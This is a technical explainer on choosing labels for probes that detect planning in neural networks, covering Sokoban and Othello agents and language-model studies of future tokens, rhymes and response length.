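Suppose an agent starts on a1, in the southwest corner of a three-by-three grid. It moves east to b1, east to c1, west to b1, and north to b2, where the episode ends. Let $s_t$ be the agent's square after $t$ moves, and let $T$ be the number of moves in the episode, which is four here.

The fixed-horizon label is the agent's square exactly $k$ steps ahead:

$$F_k(t) = s_{t+k}.$$

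For a next-event label, let $\tau_x(t)$ be the number of the first move after time $t$ that brings the agent onto square $x$. If $d_j$ is the direction of move $j$, the label for square $x$ is

$$N_x(t) = d_{\tau_x(t)}, \text{ or "never" if there is no such move.}$$

A simpler label records only whether the agent will arrive on the square before the episode ends:

$$A_x(t) = 1 \text{ if } \tau_x(t) \text{ exists, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

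The last label adds up all the agent's future visits to a square and gives later ones less weight:

$$D_x(t) = \sum_{j=0}^{T-t} \gamma^j \, \mathbb{1}\{s_{t+j} = x\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If the future is uncertain, the average of this sum over possible futures is called the successor representation. Dayan (1993) proposed it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* as a way for a learner to judge which states are similar, meaning that they tend to lead to the same later states. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) illustrates this with two points on either side of a wall, which are close on a map but many steps apart for an agent that has to walk around it.

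The table gives all four labels for the example, with $k = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The last column shows what happens if the agent waits one step on c1. Squares that aren't listed are labelled "never", "no" or zero.

| Label | At the start | After the first move | At the start, if the agent will wait on c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square exactly three steps ahead | b1 | b2 | c1 |
| Direction of next arrival | b1: east; c1: east; b2: north | b1: west; c1: east; b2: north | b1: east; c1: east; b2: north |
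| Arrival before the episode ends | b1, c1, b2 | b1, c1, b2 | b1, c1, b2 |
| Discounted visits | a1: 1; b1: 1.63; c1: 0.81; b2: 0.66 | b1: 1.81; c1: 0.90; b2: 0.73 | a1: 1; b1: 1.56; c1: 1.54; b2: 0.59 |

Waiting changes the fixed-horizon label but neither of the arrival labels. It also nearly doubles the discounted label for c1, because that label counts every step the agent spends on a square. A researcher who doesn't want to treat pauses as visits could count only arrivals.

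A fixed-horizon label is also undefined near the end of an episode. In the example, no square is three steps ahead once the agent has made two moves. In Bush and colleagues' training data, the average episode lasted about 36 steps, so roughly 28% of positions have no action ten steps ahead. The remaining positions come disproportionately from long episodes, which may be harder puzzles. A researcher comparing accuracy at one and ten steps should therefore use the same positions for both.

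### How discounting sets the reach

A visit $j$ steps ahead has a weight of $\gamma^j$, so the discount determines how much distant visits matter.

| Steps ahead | Weight at a discount of 0.97 | Weight at a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.005 |

Distant visits matter even less if the researcher trains the probe to minimize squared error. At a discount of 0.9, missing a visit one step ahead gives a squared error of 0.81, while missing one 50 steps ahead gives about 0.00003. The probe could fit the label almost perfectly without any information about the distant future.

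Both Sokoban teams trained their agents with a discount of 0.97, so that is a reasonable value to try first. The training discount makes the agent value later rewards less, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent store distant parts of its plan more weakly.

Like the other labels, discounted visits depend on the agent's behaviour. *Predictive representations* (2024) gives an example in which an agent navigates to a goal. For the same pair of squares, the discounted number of visits is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it follows the best route.

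A single discounted value can be the same for one visit soon and several visits later. At a discount of 0.9, one visit in two steps gives 0.81, and so do two later visits, one in 6 steps and another in 12. A second label with a different discount would separate these cases. At 0.97, the single visit gives 0.94 and the two later visits give 1.53.

Neither Sokoban study probed for discounted visits, but such visits might explain how the second DRC computes its value estimate. If the network stored the discounted visits for each square, it could add them up over the board and multiply by −0.1, the penalty for each step, to get the step penalties' contribution to the estimate. Probing single squares would help show whether the network stores discounted visits or, as the researchers suspected, only which squares the agent will step on.

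### How delays damage a fixed horizon

Suppose a network stores a correct list of its next ten moves, but on each step there is an independent 10% chance that the agent pauses instead of making its next planned move. The tenth move on the list happens on the tenth step only if the agent never pauses, which has a probability of

$$(1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

In the other 65% of cases, the label for the tenth step is either a pause or a move from earlier in the list. Some of these labels will still match the planned move, because routes often go straight for several steps. If half of them do, a probe that reads the list perfectly will be only about 67% accurate ($0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.5$). A researcher could easily mistake this low accuracy for a sign of a poor plan or a poor probe.

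This assumes the pauses are unplanned. If the agent plans to wait on the fourth step, it can include the wait in its list, and the fixed-horizon label will be correct. A label for the word five places ahead in a text has the same weakness, since one extra adjective shifts every later word.

### An agent that walks in circles

In their 2024 study of the second DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a cycle without touching a box. This seems wasteful because the agent loses points for every step. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps.

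They argue that the agent paces like this to get more time to compute. When they made it stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also made it stand still just as it was about to start a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original route for at least 30 steps.

The agent also seems to need the extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. The box-directions probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% elsewhere, and it rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Together with the experiments on standing still, this is good evidence that most of the pacing is not accidental.

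A label such as "the action in three steps" would often record a pacing move unrelated to how the agent intends to solve the puzzle. Pacing also delays every later move by several steps. Box directions avoid both problems because the agent doesn't touch any boxes while it paces. Agent directions are more vulnerable because, if the agent paces across a square that it will need later, the next-event label for that square records the pacing move instead of the useful one.

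Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. They infer that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle. If so, it is unlikely to have included the cycle's moves in a numbered plan, although the network might store this information in a way the linear probe couldn't read.

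The 12.8% figure also gives a rough idea of how common pacing is. If a share $p$ of steps are in cycles, always answering yes has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, which equals 12.8% when $p$ is about 7%. Pacing steps come in groups, so more ten-step stretches avoid them than the 48% expected if they were independent pauses. If each cycle lasted four steps, about 77% of these stretches would avoid them, and the rest would usually shift by more than one step. The delay would probably be more common early in the episode, a period that Taufeeque and colleagues excluded from their probe data.

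### A plan without step numbers

Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a represented plan doesn't require a step count. Let $z_t$ be the network's activations now, $s_k$ a possible future state of the game, and $a_k$ the action the agent takes if it reaches that state. The network represents a plan if a simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, can predict the action from the other two:

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k).$$

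They also require that changing $z_t$ changes the agent's plan as $m$ predicts. The model receives the future state but not the number of steps until the agent reaches it, so its prediction is the same if the agent arrives late.

The map of box directions roughly fits this definition. If the agent is about to push the box on c2 in some future state, the arrow at c2 predicts which way it will push. But a state also includes the positions of all the boxes, so the definition allows the agent to push a second box from c2 in another direction later, and a map with one arrow for each square can't represent both pushes.

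The future state can also reveal the action by itself. If a box is next to its goal square and the agent is standing behind it, the next push is obvious without any information from the network. A researcher who uses this definition should compare the probe with a baseline that receives $s_k$ but not $z_t$, because only the probe's improvement over this baseline is evidence that the network has already chosen the action.

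Pacing is a problem for this definition because a cycle begins and ends in the same state, but the agent acts differently the second time because its memory has changed. The model $m$ makes only one prediction for that state, so it must be wrong at least once. Taufeeque and colleagues require the prediction to hold on average, which allows some of these errors.

### Predicting box moves 50 steps ahead

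Taufeeque and colleagues measured how far ahead the second DRC plans by checking whether their probe had already predicted each box move at earlier steps. The probe was right for at least 90% of moves even 50 steps in advance. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the agent is still forming its plan.

The probe predicts that the agent will eventually push a box right from a particular square, and the researchers find out afterwards that the push came 50 steps later. The result is good evidence that the network represents distant events, but not that it represents when they will happen.

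The 90% figure also needs a baseline at the same distance, because some late pushes may be easy to guess from the board, such as the last push of a box that stays next to its goal square for most of the episode. The figure covers only moves that occurred, so it doesn't penalize the probe for predicting pushes that never happen. The overall F1 of 86.4% does penalize those predictions, but it combines all distances.

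Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on two other networks. A smaller DRC, with one layer and one tick, had an overall F1 of 72.3% and was noticeably worse at predicting distant moves. A ResNet had an overall F1 of 84.5%, only about two percentage points below the main agent's, but its accuracy at 50 steps was about 80%. The comparison is rough because the levels used to test the probes differed in difficulty, but it suggests that networks with similar overall scores can differ considerably in how far ahead they plan.

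### What a next-event label costs

A next-event label omits repeat visits, such as the second visit to b1 in the three-by-three example. Separate labels for later visits could capture them, though each would have fewer examples than the one before.

Leaving out timing matters more when timing affects the agent's choices. Bush and colleagues also studied Mini PacMan, a simplified version of the arcade game, where the agent can eat ghosts for 20 turns after it takes a power pill. An agent that plans to catch a ghost on turn 19 needs to know roughly how long the route will take. Its arrows would be the same if the route took 25 turns and the agent arrived too late to eat the ghost.

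One solution is to add the number of steps until the event, $\tau_x(t) - t$, as a separate numerical label. A delay of one step then changes the label by one, a small error for a probe that predicts a number, whereas the same delay can turn a fixed-horizon label from "left" into "up". The researcher would have to leave out squares marked "never", because they have no step count to predict.

Nearby events can also dominate the score. In an episode of 35 moves, the first position has 35 moves ahead of it, the next has 34, and so on, for a total of 630 pairs of a position and a future move. In 305 of these pairs (48%), the move is at most ten steps away, and in only 66 (10%) is it at least 25 steps away. A probe that could predict only the next ten steps could therefore find almost half of the moves. The nearby share is probably higher if the label records only the next arrival at each square,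 because that leaves out repeat visits.

Bush and colleagues' layer 2 probe found between 81% and 84% of the agent's future arrivals in each direction. A probe that worked only for the next ten steps would probably have found fewer, but they don't report the results by distance, so it is unclear how quickly their probe's accuracy declined.

Researchers should group next-event results by how far ahead the event occurs, such as 1 to 5 steps, 6 to 15, and more than 15, and report a baseline for each group. This works for recall but is harder for precision, because a predicted event that never happens has no distance. Those errors have to be reported for all distances together.

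### Counting events instead of steps

A horizon can also be a fixed number of events. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, removing the bricks it hits. Bush and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, probing a Breakout agent for the bricks it plans to remove over the next ten hits of the ball. The label wouldn't depend on how long the ball takes to travel between hits, but it would still limit how far ahead the probe has to predict.

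In Sokoban, a comparable label would record the next five box pushes. Pacing wouldn't use up this horizon, because the agent doesn't push boxes while it paces. The label would also preserve the order of the pushes, which the map of box directions omits. The choice is easier in chess, because each step is a move and neither player can pause. Cruz's labels for moves up to seven ahead therefore count both steps and events.

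Counting events is less helpful if the agent's plan doesn't cover a fixed number of them. Bush and colleagues' results on Mini PacMan suggest this happens. In this game, the agent has to eat all the food in a maze while ghosts chase it. When it finishes, the food returns and new ghosts appear. The network was a DRC with the same number of layers and ticks as their Sokoban agent.

They first tried Agent Approach Direction, which had worked well in Sokoban, but found little evidence that the network represented it. After some experimentation, they had more success with two labels limited to the next 16 steps. One recorded which squares the agent would visit, and the other also recorded the directions.

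It isn't surprising that the open-ended label failed. The agent has to cover the whole maze again each time the food returns, so it will revisit many squares, but often so late that it has no reason to plan the visit yet. Its route also depends on how the ghosts move. The 16-step limit excludes these distant visits. It also makes the label less sensitive to delays than a label for exactly 16 steps ahead, because a one-step delay changes the label only for visits at the edge of the window.

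Bush and colleagues doubt that the agent plans exactly 16 steps ahead. Its plans often seem to lead to a pill or an edible ghost, however far away it is, which may explain why the scores were still fairly low. They chose the 16-step window after trying other labels and don't report how many they tried, so the choice may also have been partly luck. A better label might record the squares the agent will visit before it next eats a pill or a ghost. If this label outperformed windows of 8, 16 and 32 steps on new episodes, that would be good evidence that the agent plans from one such event to the next.

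Bush and colleagues also describe the 16-step labels in two different ways. Their text defines the labels by the squares the agent will step off, while their figure captions refer to squares it will step onto. The word "approach" in the labels' names fits the captions better.

The difference might affect Bush and colleagues' conclusions. A probe that read one square did almost as well as one that read a 3 × 3 patch on the label without directions, but much worse on the label with directions. Bush and colleagues can't tell whether the agent stores only which squares it will visit or spreads the directions over several positions. But if the label recorded departures and the agent stored arrivals, the direction would be one square away from the square the smaller probe read. The label without directions would hardly be affected, because the agent steps both onto and off nearly every square on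 its route. Training single-square probes on both departures and arrivals would settle this.

### Odd and even distances in two-player games

In a two-player game, the horizon can also change the coordinate frame. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc on some future Othello board belongs to the player who is to move now, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. After $k$ moves, the same player is to move again if $k$ is even, and the opponent is to move if $k$ is odd. From the standpoint of whoever is to move then, the disc's label is

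$$m_k = (-1)^k m.$$

For any fixed $k$, this either changes nothing or swaps "mine" and "theirs" every time, which is harmless.

The swap becomes a problem when the distance varies. Suppose the label records who will own the disc on d4 when a player next takes a corner, from the standpoint of the player who takes it. Let $n$ be the number of moves before the corner move, so that $n = 0$ means the player to move takes the corner immediately. The label is then

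$$m \times (-1)^n.$$

If the network stores the future owner of d4 relative to the player to move now, the probe has to multiply this by +1 for even distances and −1 for odd ones. The same product prevented linear probes from reading disc colours in Othello-GPT. If odd and even distances are equally common and unrelated to who owns the disc, the probe will do no better than chance. If 70% of the distances are even, it can be right 70% of the time by treating them all as even, and the researcher may conclude that the network has a weak representation of the future board when it has a perfect one.

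The easiest solution is to describe every future event from the standpoint of the player whose turn it is now, which makes the label $m$. But a network might store future boards from the standpoint of the player who will move then, in which case this label would contain the product. Researchers can check this with Nanda's method by training separate probes for odd and even distances and comparing their directions.

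In Othello, even a fixed horizon can mix boards where the same player is to move with boards where the opponent is. A player with no legal move has to pass, so the opponent moves twice in a row, and the board four moves ahead then falls on the other player's turn. Counting each pass as a move keeps the turns alternating.

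## Future words and response properties in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A probe can be trained to predict the token a fixed number of places ahead, a word with a particular role, such as the last word of a line of verse, or a property of the whole response, such as its length. On ordinary text, linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line were far better at predicting the rhyme word of the second, which was also about eight tokens away.

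### Tokens at a fixed distance

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict what GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model, would write after its next token, using the activations of a single token at one layer. For the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New", and the labels are the two tokens after it, "York" and "City". They predicted at most three tokens beyond the next one, and used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

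The simplest method was a linear probe with one class for every token in the vocabulary. A more accurate method inserted the activations into a second run of GPT-J, at the end of a ten-token prompt optimized for this purpose, and used the model's remaining layers to make the prediction. It reached more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of word pairs. At layer 14, where the optimized prompt worked best, the linear probe's accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 29.2%, depending on the type of token it read.

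The 48% probably overstates how much information about future words the activations contain. The second run also received the tokens in between, so its input already included "New York" when it had to predict "City". A useful baseline would supply the same prompt and tokens with activations from an unrelated sentence. The layers after the insertion may also compute a continuation themselves, and researchers usually keep probes small to avoid this problem. The linear probes had neither the extra tokens nor the extra layers, and they still beat the word-pair baseline, though by much less.

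Accuracy on names of several tokens was similar or slightly lower (44%, 42% and 37% at the three distances), so long names don't explain the results. Predictable text may explain more, because accuracy for the nearest of the three tokens rose from 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30% to 95% where that probability was above 90%.

A probe's correct prediction doesn't show that the model prepared for later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

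Training normally adjusts the computation at each position to reduce errors at later positions as well as at its own. To tell pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues removed the influence of later positions, so that training did not reward preparing for later tokens. A small GPT-2 model with ordinary training had a loss of 3.28, where lower is better, and one with this "myopic" training had a loss of 3.40. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text (1.93 of 2.05), which favours breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison across sizes is less direct, because those experiments started from models that had already had ordinary training.

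Wu and colleagues used probes only on artificial data, in a task where preparation helps. The model receives a random number $x$ at each position and sometimes has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten positions. It never needs $\sin(10x)$ at the position of $x$ itself, yet a linear probe found it there after the first layer. The probe could not have derived this value from the input, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ are almost uncorrelated. This makes $\sin(10x)$ an unusually clean label for preparation, but the researchers could use it only because they had designed the task and knew what was worth preparing.

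### Letting the distance vary

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues object that earlier experiments fix the distance between a token and the planned word in advance. There is no reason a model that plans a word should plan it exactly four tokens ahead. The objection applies to Pal and colleagues' probes, but less to Wu and colleagues' experiments on text, which don't depend on any particular distance.

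Nainani and colleagues instead search for any future token that the model might be planning. They use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature has a direction in the activations, and the model's output layer can convert this direction into a score for every token. A feature counts as planning a future token if it passes two tests:

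- The future token is among the tokens that the feature's direction scores highest.
- Subtracting the feature changes the next token and at least one other token on the way to the future one, and the future token disappears from the output.

They applied this to Gemma-2-2B on the first 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version solved. The method identified planning in 13 tasks, improvisation in 11, and neither in the other 36. In one of the 13, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. It was already planning this "1" eight tokens earlier, when it was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and its code failed the tests. In another task, it planned the word "sort" while predicting "digits", which came almost immediately before. A probe that only predicts the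 token eight positions ahead could have found the first plan but not the second.

The base Gemma-2-2B model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it seemed to have two plans for a formula, one leading to the correct "2" and the other to a minus sign. Suppressing the feature for the minus sign led it to write the correct formula, which is good evidence that the feature affected the outcome. A label that records only what the model wrote would have missed the correct plan.

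Even with a free choice of distance, the method detects only a narrow kind of plan. It looks for features that favour one exact token, so it could miss a plan for a type of word or for the general shape of a function. The second test also excludes plans that haven't yet affected the next token. A strong intervention can change a text so much that a future word disappears for reasons unrelated to planning. Nainani and colleagues excluded nonsensical outputs, but suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would be a more informative check.

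### From ordinary text to couplets

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used a fixed distance only as a control. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue 1,200 samples of ordinary text and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it overlapped at every layer with the accuracy of a baseline using only token frequencies.

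They then had the models complete 1,200 rhyming couplets and kept 200 of them for testing. In one example, the first line ends in "fright" and the model writes "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The label is the last word of the second line, here "night". A probe that read the line break between the lines predicted this word far better than the general-text probe predicted a token eight places ahead.

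A single extra word shows how the two labels differ:

| Label at the line break | "and hoped that dawn would end the night" | "and hoped that dawn would soon end the night" |
|---|---|---|
| Word eight places ahead | night | the |
| Last word of the line | night | night |
| Rhyme family of the last word | -ight | -ight |

The type of text changed along with the label, and the reading position moved from arbitrary points in a text to the end of a line. A shortage of data can't explain the weak results on ordinary text, because those probes probably had about a hundred times as many training examples as the couplet probes. Every position in a sample provides an example, whereas each couplet provides only one for a given reading position.

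Ma and Rui isolated the effect of the position where the probe reads the model's activations. Probes on the second line had the same text and label as the probe at the line break and were closer to the rhyme word, but they did worse. In Gemma-3-27B, moving the probe one token, from the line break to the first word of the second line, lowered accuracy by as much as 0.38. Distance to the rhyme word alone therefore doesn't explain the probe's success at the line break.

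The effects of the label and the type of text are still confounded. A researcher could separate them by using activations at the line break in couplets to predict the token exactly eight places ahead, wherever the line ends. If this probe did almost as well as the one for the rhyme word, the benefit would come mainly from couplets being predictable. A larger drop would be evidence that the rhyme word is special. The reverse experiment would use activations at the start of a sentence in ordinary prose to predict the sentence's last word.

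Anyone who sees that the first line ends in "fright" can also guess "night" without knowing anything about the model. Probes on the activations at "fright" itself were accurate in early layers, where those activations probably contain little more than the word's identity. A fair baseline for probes at the line break would therefore be a probe given only the last word of the first line.

### Exact words and rhyme families

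Ma and Rui trained their probes to predict exact words, then scored each prediction on whether it matched the exact word and whether it rhymed. These scores correspond to different plans. A model might have selected "night" by the end of the first line, or it might have stored only the sound and selected the word later.

Suppose that after first lines ending in "fright", a model chooses "night" 40% of the time, "light" 30%, "sight" 20% and "bright" 10%. A probe that detects only the rhyme sound does best by always guessing "night", which gets the exact word right 40% of the time and the rhyme right every time. Many of the exact-word results count a prediction as correct if the right word is among the probe's top five guesses. By that standard, this probe would score 100%, because it could list all four words. A top-five score is therefore poor evidence that the model represents a particular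 word, rather than only the rhyme, when the rhyme family has few common members.

Predicting exact words also takes far more data. The probe for Qwen3-32B has a class for each of 151,936 tokens and reads 5,120 activations, which comes to about 778 million weights. It was trained on 1,000 couplets, so it had no examples of most words. A probe with one class per rhyme family would have more examples of each class and might detect information that the exact-word probe missed. The rhyme score is also imperfect because the pronouncing dictionary that Ma and Rui used doesn't cover every valid rhyme.

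The advantage of the line break over the first word of the second line generally grew with model size. It rose from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 0.38 in the largest, with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero, but it was clear in the largest model of each family.

Some of this trend may reflect how often the models rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations for the last word of the first line with those for a word from another rhyme family, Qwen3-0.6B rhymed the second line with the new word only 1% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen3-32B. The small model probably rhymed rarely even without the replacement, so there was little for its probe to detect. Comparing only the couplets in which each model rhymed would show how much of the trend reflects planning.

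### Which models use the line break

These replacements are called activation patching, the method Jenner and colleagues used in their chess experiments. For example, Ma and Rui took first lines ending in "fright" and "fear", replaced the activations at one position in the "fright" version with those from the "fear" version, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives this rate when they patched all layers.

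| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the last word lost most of its influence around layer 30, just as the line break gained it. The rate for the line break peaked at 0.63 in layer 33. The 95% confidence interval is wide (0.48 to 0.78) because there were only five pairs of prompts, but a second method on more prompts showed the same shift. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only this route gave a rate of 57%, while patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

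Probes could also decode the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so probing alone would not have revealed this difference. In those models, later computation apparently uses the rhyme word itself rather than the copy at the line break.

Reading positions also have to match across models by the token's function rather than its distance from the rhyme word. Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine the comma and the line break into a single token, while Gemma-3 uses two. A researcher who always patched the token after the rhyme word would patch the comma in Gemma-3-27B, find an effect close to zero, and might conclude that none of the models uses the line break.

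*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence for planned rhymes, from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Nainani and colleagues describe it, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The model normally ended the second line in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

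This result concerns exact words, because "rabbit" and "habit" belong to the same rhyme family. Ma and Rui counted any word in the new rhyme family as a success, so their result shows that Gemma-3-27B uses the sound stored at the line break, but not that it has chosen a specific word. A closer comparison would be to suppress one candidate in Gemma-3-27B and check whether it switches to another in the same family. The Haiku example also shows a problem with labels that allow only one correct word, since a probe that gave "habit" a high probability would be penalized for detecting a real candidate.

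When Nainani and colleagues gave a similar prompt to Gemma-2-2B, the model also ended its line in "habit", but no feature passed both of their tests. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the word. A model that seems to plan a rhyme and one that improvises can therefore produce the same rhyme.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about open models. According to Ma and Rui, it found that most models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in their title that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The probe results for couplets fit that claim, but the patching results suggest that size is not enough, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break even though it has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

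### Labels for a whole response

A coarser label describes the response as a whole. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six properties of the response from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They chose properties that the first token of the response doesn't reveal. The last column of the table lists a possible way to predict each label from the prompt text alone.

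| Label | What it records | What the prompt might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | number of tokens | broad questions invite long answers |
| Reasoning steps | number of steps in a maths solution | harder problems need more steps |
| Story character | the animal that the model introduces | the opening sentence may suggest one |
| Multiple-choice answer | the option chosen after an explanation | the question usually determines the answer |
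| Answer confidence | whether the model's answer is correct | some topics are harder than others |
| Factual consistency | whether the model judges a claim correctly | some false claims are easier to recognize |

The probes were nonlinear, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. For both numerical labels, their predictions correlated with the true values, strongly in instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the others. For the other four labels, they did better than random guessing. They also worked, though less accurately, on a second dataset for the same task, so their performance didn't come only from quirks of one dataset.

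Random guessing is too weak a baseline for showing that a model plans its response, because a probe can beat it using only the type of question in the prompt. Dong and colleagues nevertheless treat any nontrivial prediction as evidence of planning. They argue that simple correlations are unlikely to explain the predictions because the information builds up over several layers. But a model also needs several layers to process a question, and a probe could use the result to predict the length of any sensible answer.

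A better baseline would use one model's activations to predict the lengths of another model's responses to the same prompts. If these predictions were as accurate as those from the second model's own activations, length would be mostly a property of the prompt. More accurate predictions from the second model's own activations would be evidence that those activations contain something specific to its response.

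The multiple-choice label needs a different test, because predicting the answer from the text means answering the question. A successful probe may be detecting the option that the model represents as correct rather than the one it will write, just as the correct line in chess can differ from Leela's own. The informative cases are the questions that the model answers incorrectly.

A probe at the end of the prompt is also too early to predict some choices. Dong and colleagues had each model always write its most probable token, so each prompt led to one response. If a model instead picks tokens partly at random, the probe can predict only the average length or the probability of each animal. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging the label over about ten responses, or training the probe to predict the whole distribution.

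The paper also tests its probes for story character and answer confidence at later points in the response. Accuracy starts high, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The paper interprets this as a shift from an overall plan to local word choice and back. However, it reuses the same trained probes at every point, so accuracy would also fall if the model kept its plan but stored it in a different format partway through the response. Training a new probe at each point would distinguish the two explanations.

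### When the prompt states the label

The problem of the prompt is especially clear in experiments on response length. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, developed a training method that helps models write responses of a requested length. To test whether a model plans its length, they trained linear probes on 100 prompts to predict the length of its response. At the first token of the response, the probes' predictions barely correlated with response length in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but the correlation rose sharply around layer 10. It was highest in the model trained with LARFT.

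These prompts came from a benchmark that asks for responses of a particular length, so a probe could do well just by finding the requested number. Let $c$ be the requested length, and suppose the model writes $c + e$ words, where the error $e$ is unrelated to $c$. If $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the two, a probe that reads $c$ perfectly and nothing else has a correlation with the actual length of

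$$r = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

The requests ranged from 128 to 512 words. If they were evenly spread, $\sigma_c$ would be about 111 words. The correlation would then be 0.71 for a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 110 words, and 0.94 for one with a standard deviation of 40. The model that follows the requested length more closely gets the higher score, even though the probe reads only the instruction in both cases. On the same benchmark, training with LARFT reduced the average deviation from the requested length from 31% to 11%, so we should expect some increase in the correlation even if the model's representation of length did not change.

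Zhang and colleagues used the actual length as their label to test the model's behaviour rather than its understanding of the instruction. The error, $e$, would be a better label for this purpose. A probe that could predict at the first token whether the response would be too long or too short would have detected something that the prompt doesn't state.

They also trained probes at the last token of the response, where length was readable from layer 2 onwards. The label is the same, but the text already exists by then, so a high score shows that the model tracks length rather than that it plans. Tracking length doesn't guarantee control over it either. Training a model only to count the words in finished texts barely changed how well it followed length instructions, with scores on one of the main benchmarks going from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B.

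### The next paragraph

Labels can also cover a span of text longer than a word but shorter than a whole response. In *ParaScopes* (2025), Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues try to recover the content of the next paragraph from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the blank line before it. Ma and Rui count this among the works showing that some models contain information compatible with planning.

Two paragraphs are unlikely to be identical, so Pochinkov and colleagues use several measures of similarity instead of scoring exact matches. For one of these, a language model follows a rubric to rate subject, named entities and details separately. The separate ratings are useful because the subject is much easier to guess than the details. If a response about photosynthesis has just described how plants capture light, the next paragraph will probably describe how they make sugar, whichever model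 is writing.

At the blank line, the model has both the prompt and its own earlier paragraphs as context, so a baseline should use both. One baseline is to have another language model predict the next paragraph from the same text. Another is to generate several continuations with the original model from the same blank line. Since Pochinkov and colleagues sampled tokens with some randomness, the continuations will differ, and their similarity to each other indicates how accurate a prediction from that point could be.

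### Choosing a label for text

When the text has a structural position, such as the end of a line or the argument of a function, that position is usually a better target than a fixed offset. It remains the same target when the model adds a word, and it gives the researcher a reason to expect a plan. Fixed offsets are more useful as a control, or for measuring how quickly information about the next few tokens fades. Ordinary prose has fewer positions that constrain what comes before them, but the final word of a sentence or the answer at the end of an explanation might work.

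A probe that predicts a category needs less training data than one that predicts an exact word, and it tolerates differences in wording, but the prompt often determines the category. The first line of a couplet determines the rhyme family, and a request for 300 words largely determines the length. The prompt constrains exact words less, but a probe may fail to predict them because the model has planned only the category or because the probe's training data has too few examples of each word.

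Probing several positions is worthwhile, including the word that sets the constraint, the boundary after it and a few following tokens. High accuracy at that first word may only reflect the prompt, and high accuracy just before the labelled word may come from the text already written. The boundary is the most interesting position, but a result there needs both a baseline from the earlier text and an intervention, because most of the models that Ma and Rui tested did not use the rhyme there.

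Researchers can keep the prompt from revealing the answer by holding the category, such as the rhyme, constant. They could collect several hundred couplets whose first lines all end in "fright" and train a probe at the line break to predict whether the model will write "night", "light" or "sight". Because the rhyme would always be the same, the probe could succeed only by using the rest of the first line or the model's choice of word. A second probe trained only on the text of the first line would show how much of that success the wording explains.

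## Choosing labels when the network's format is unknown

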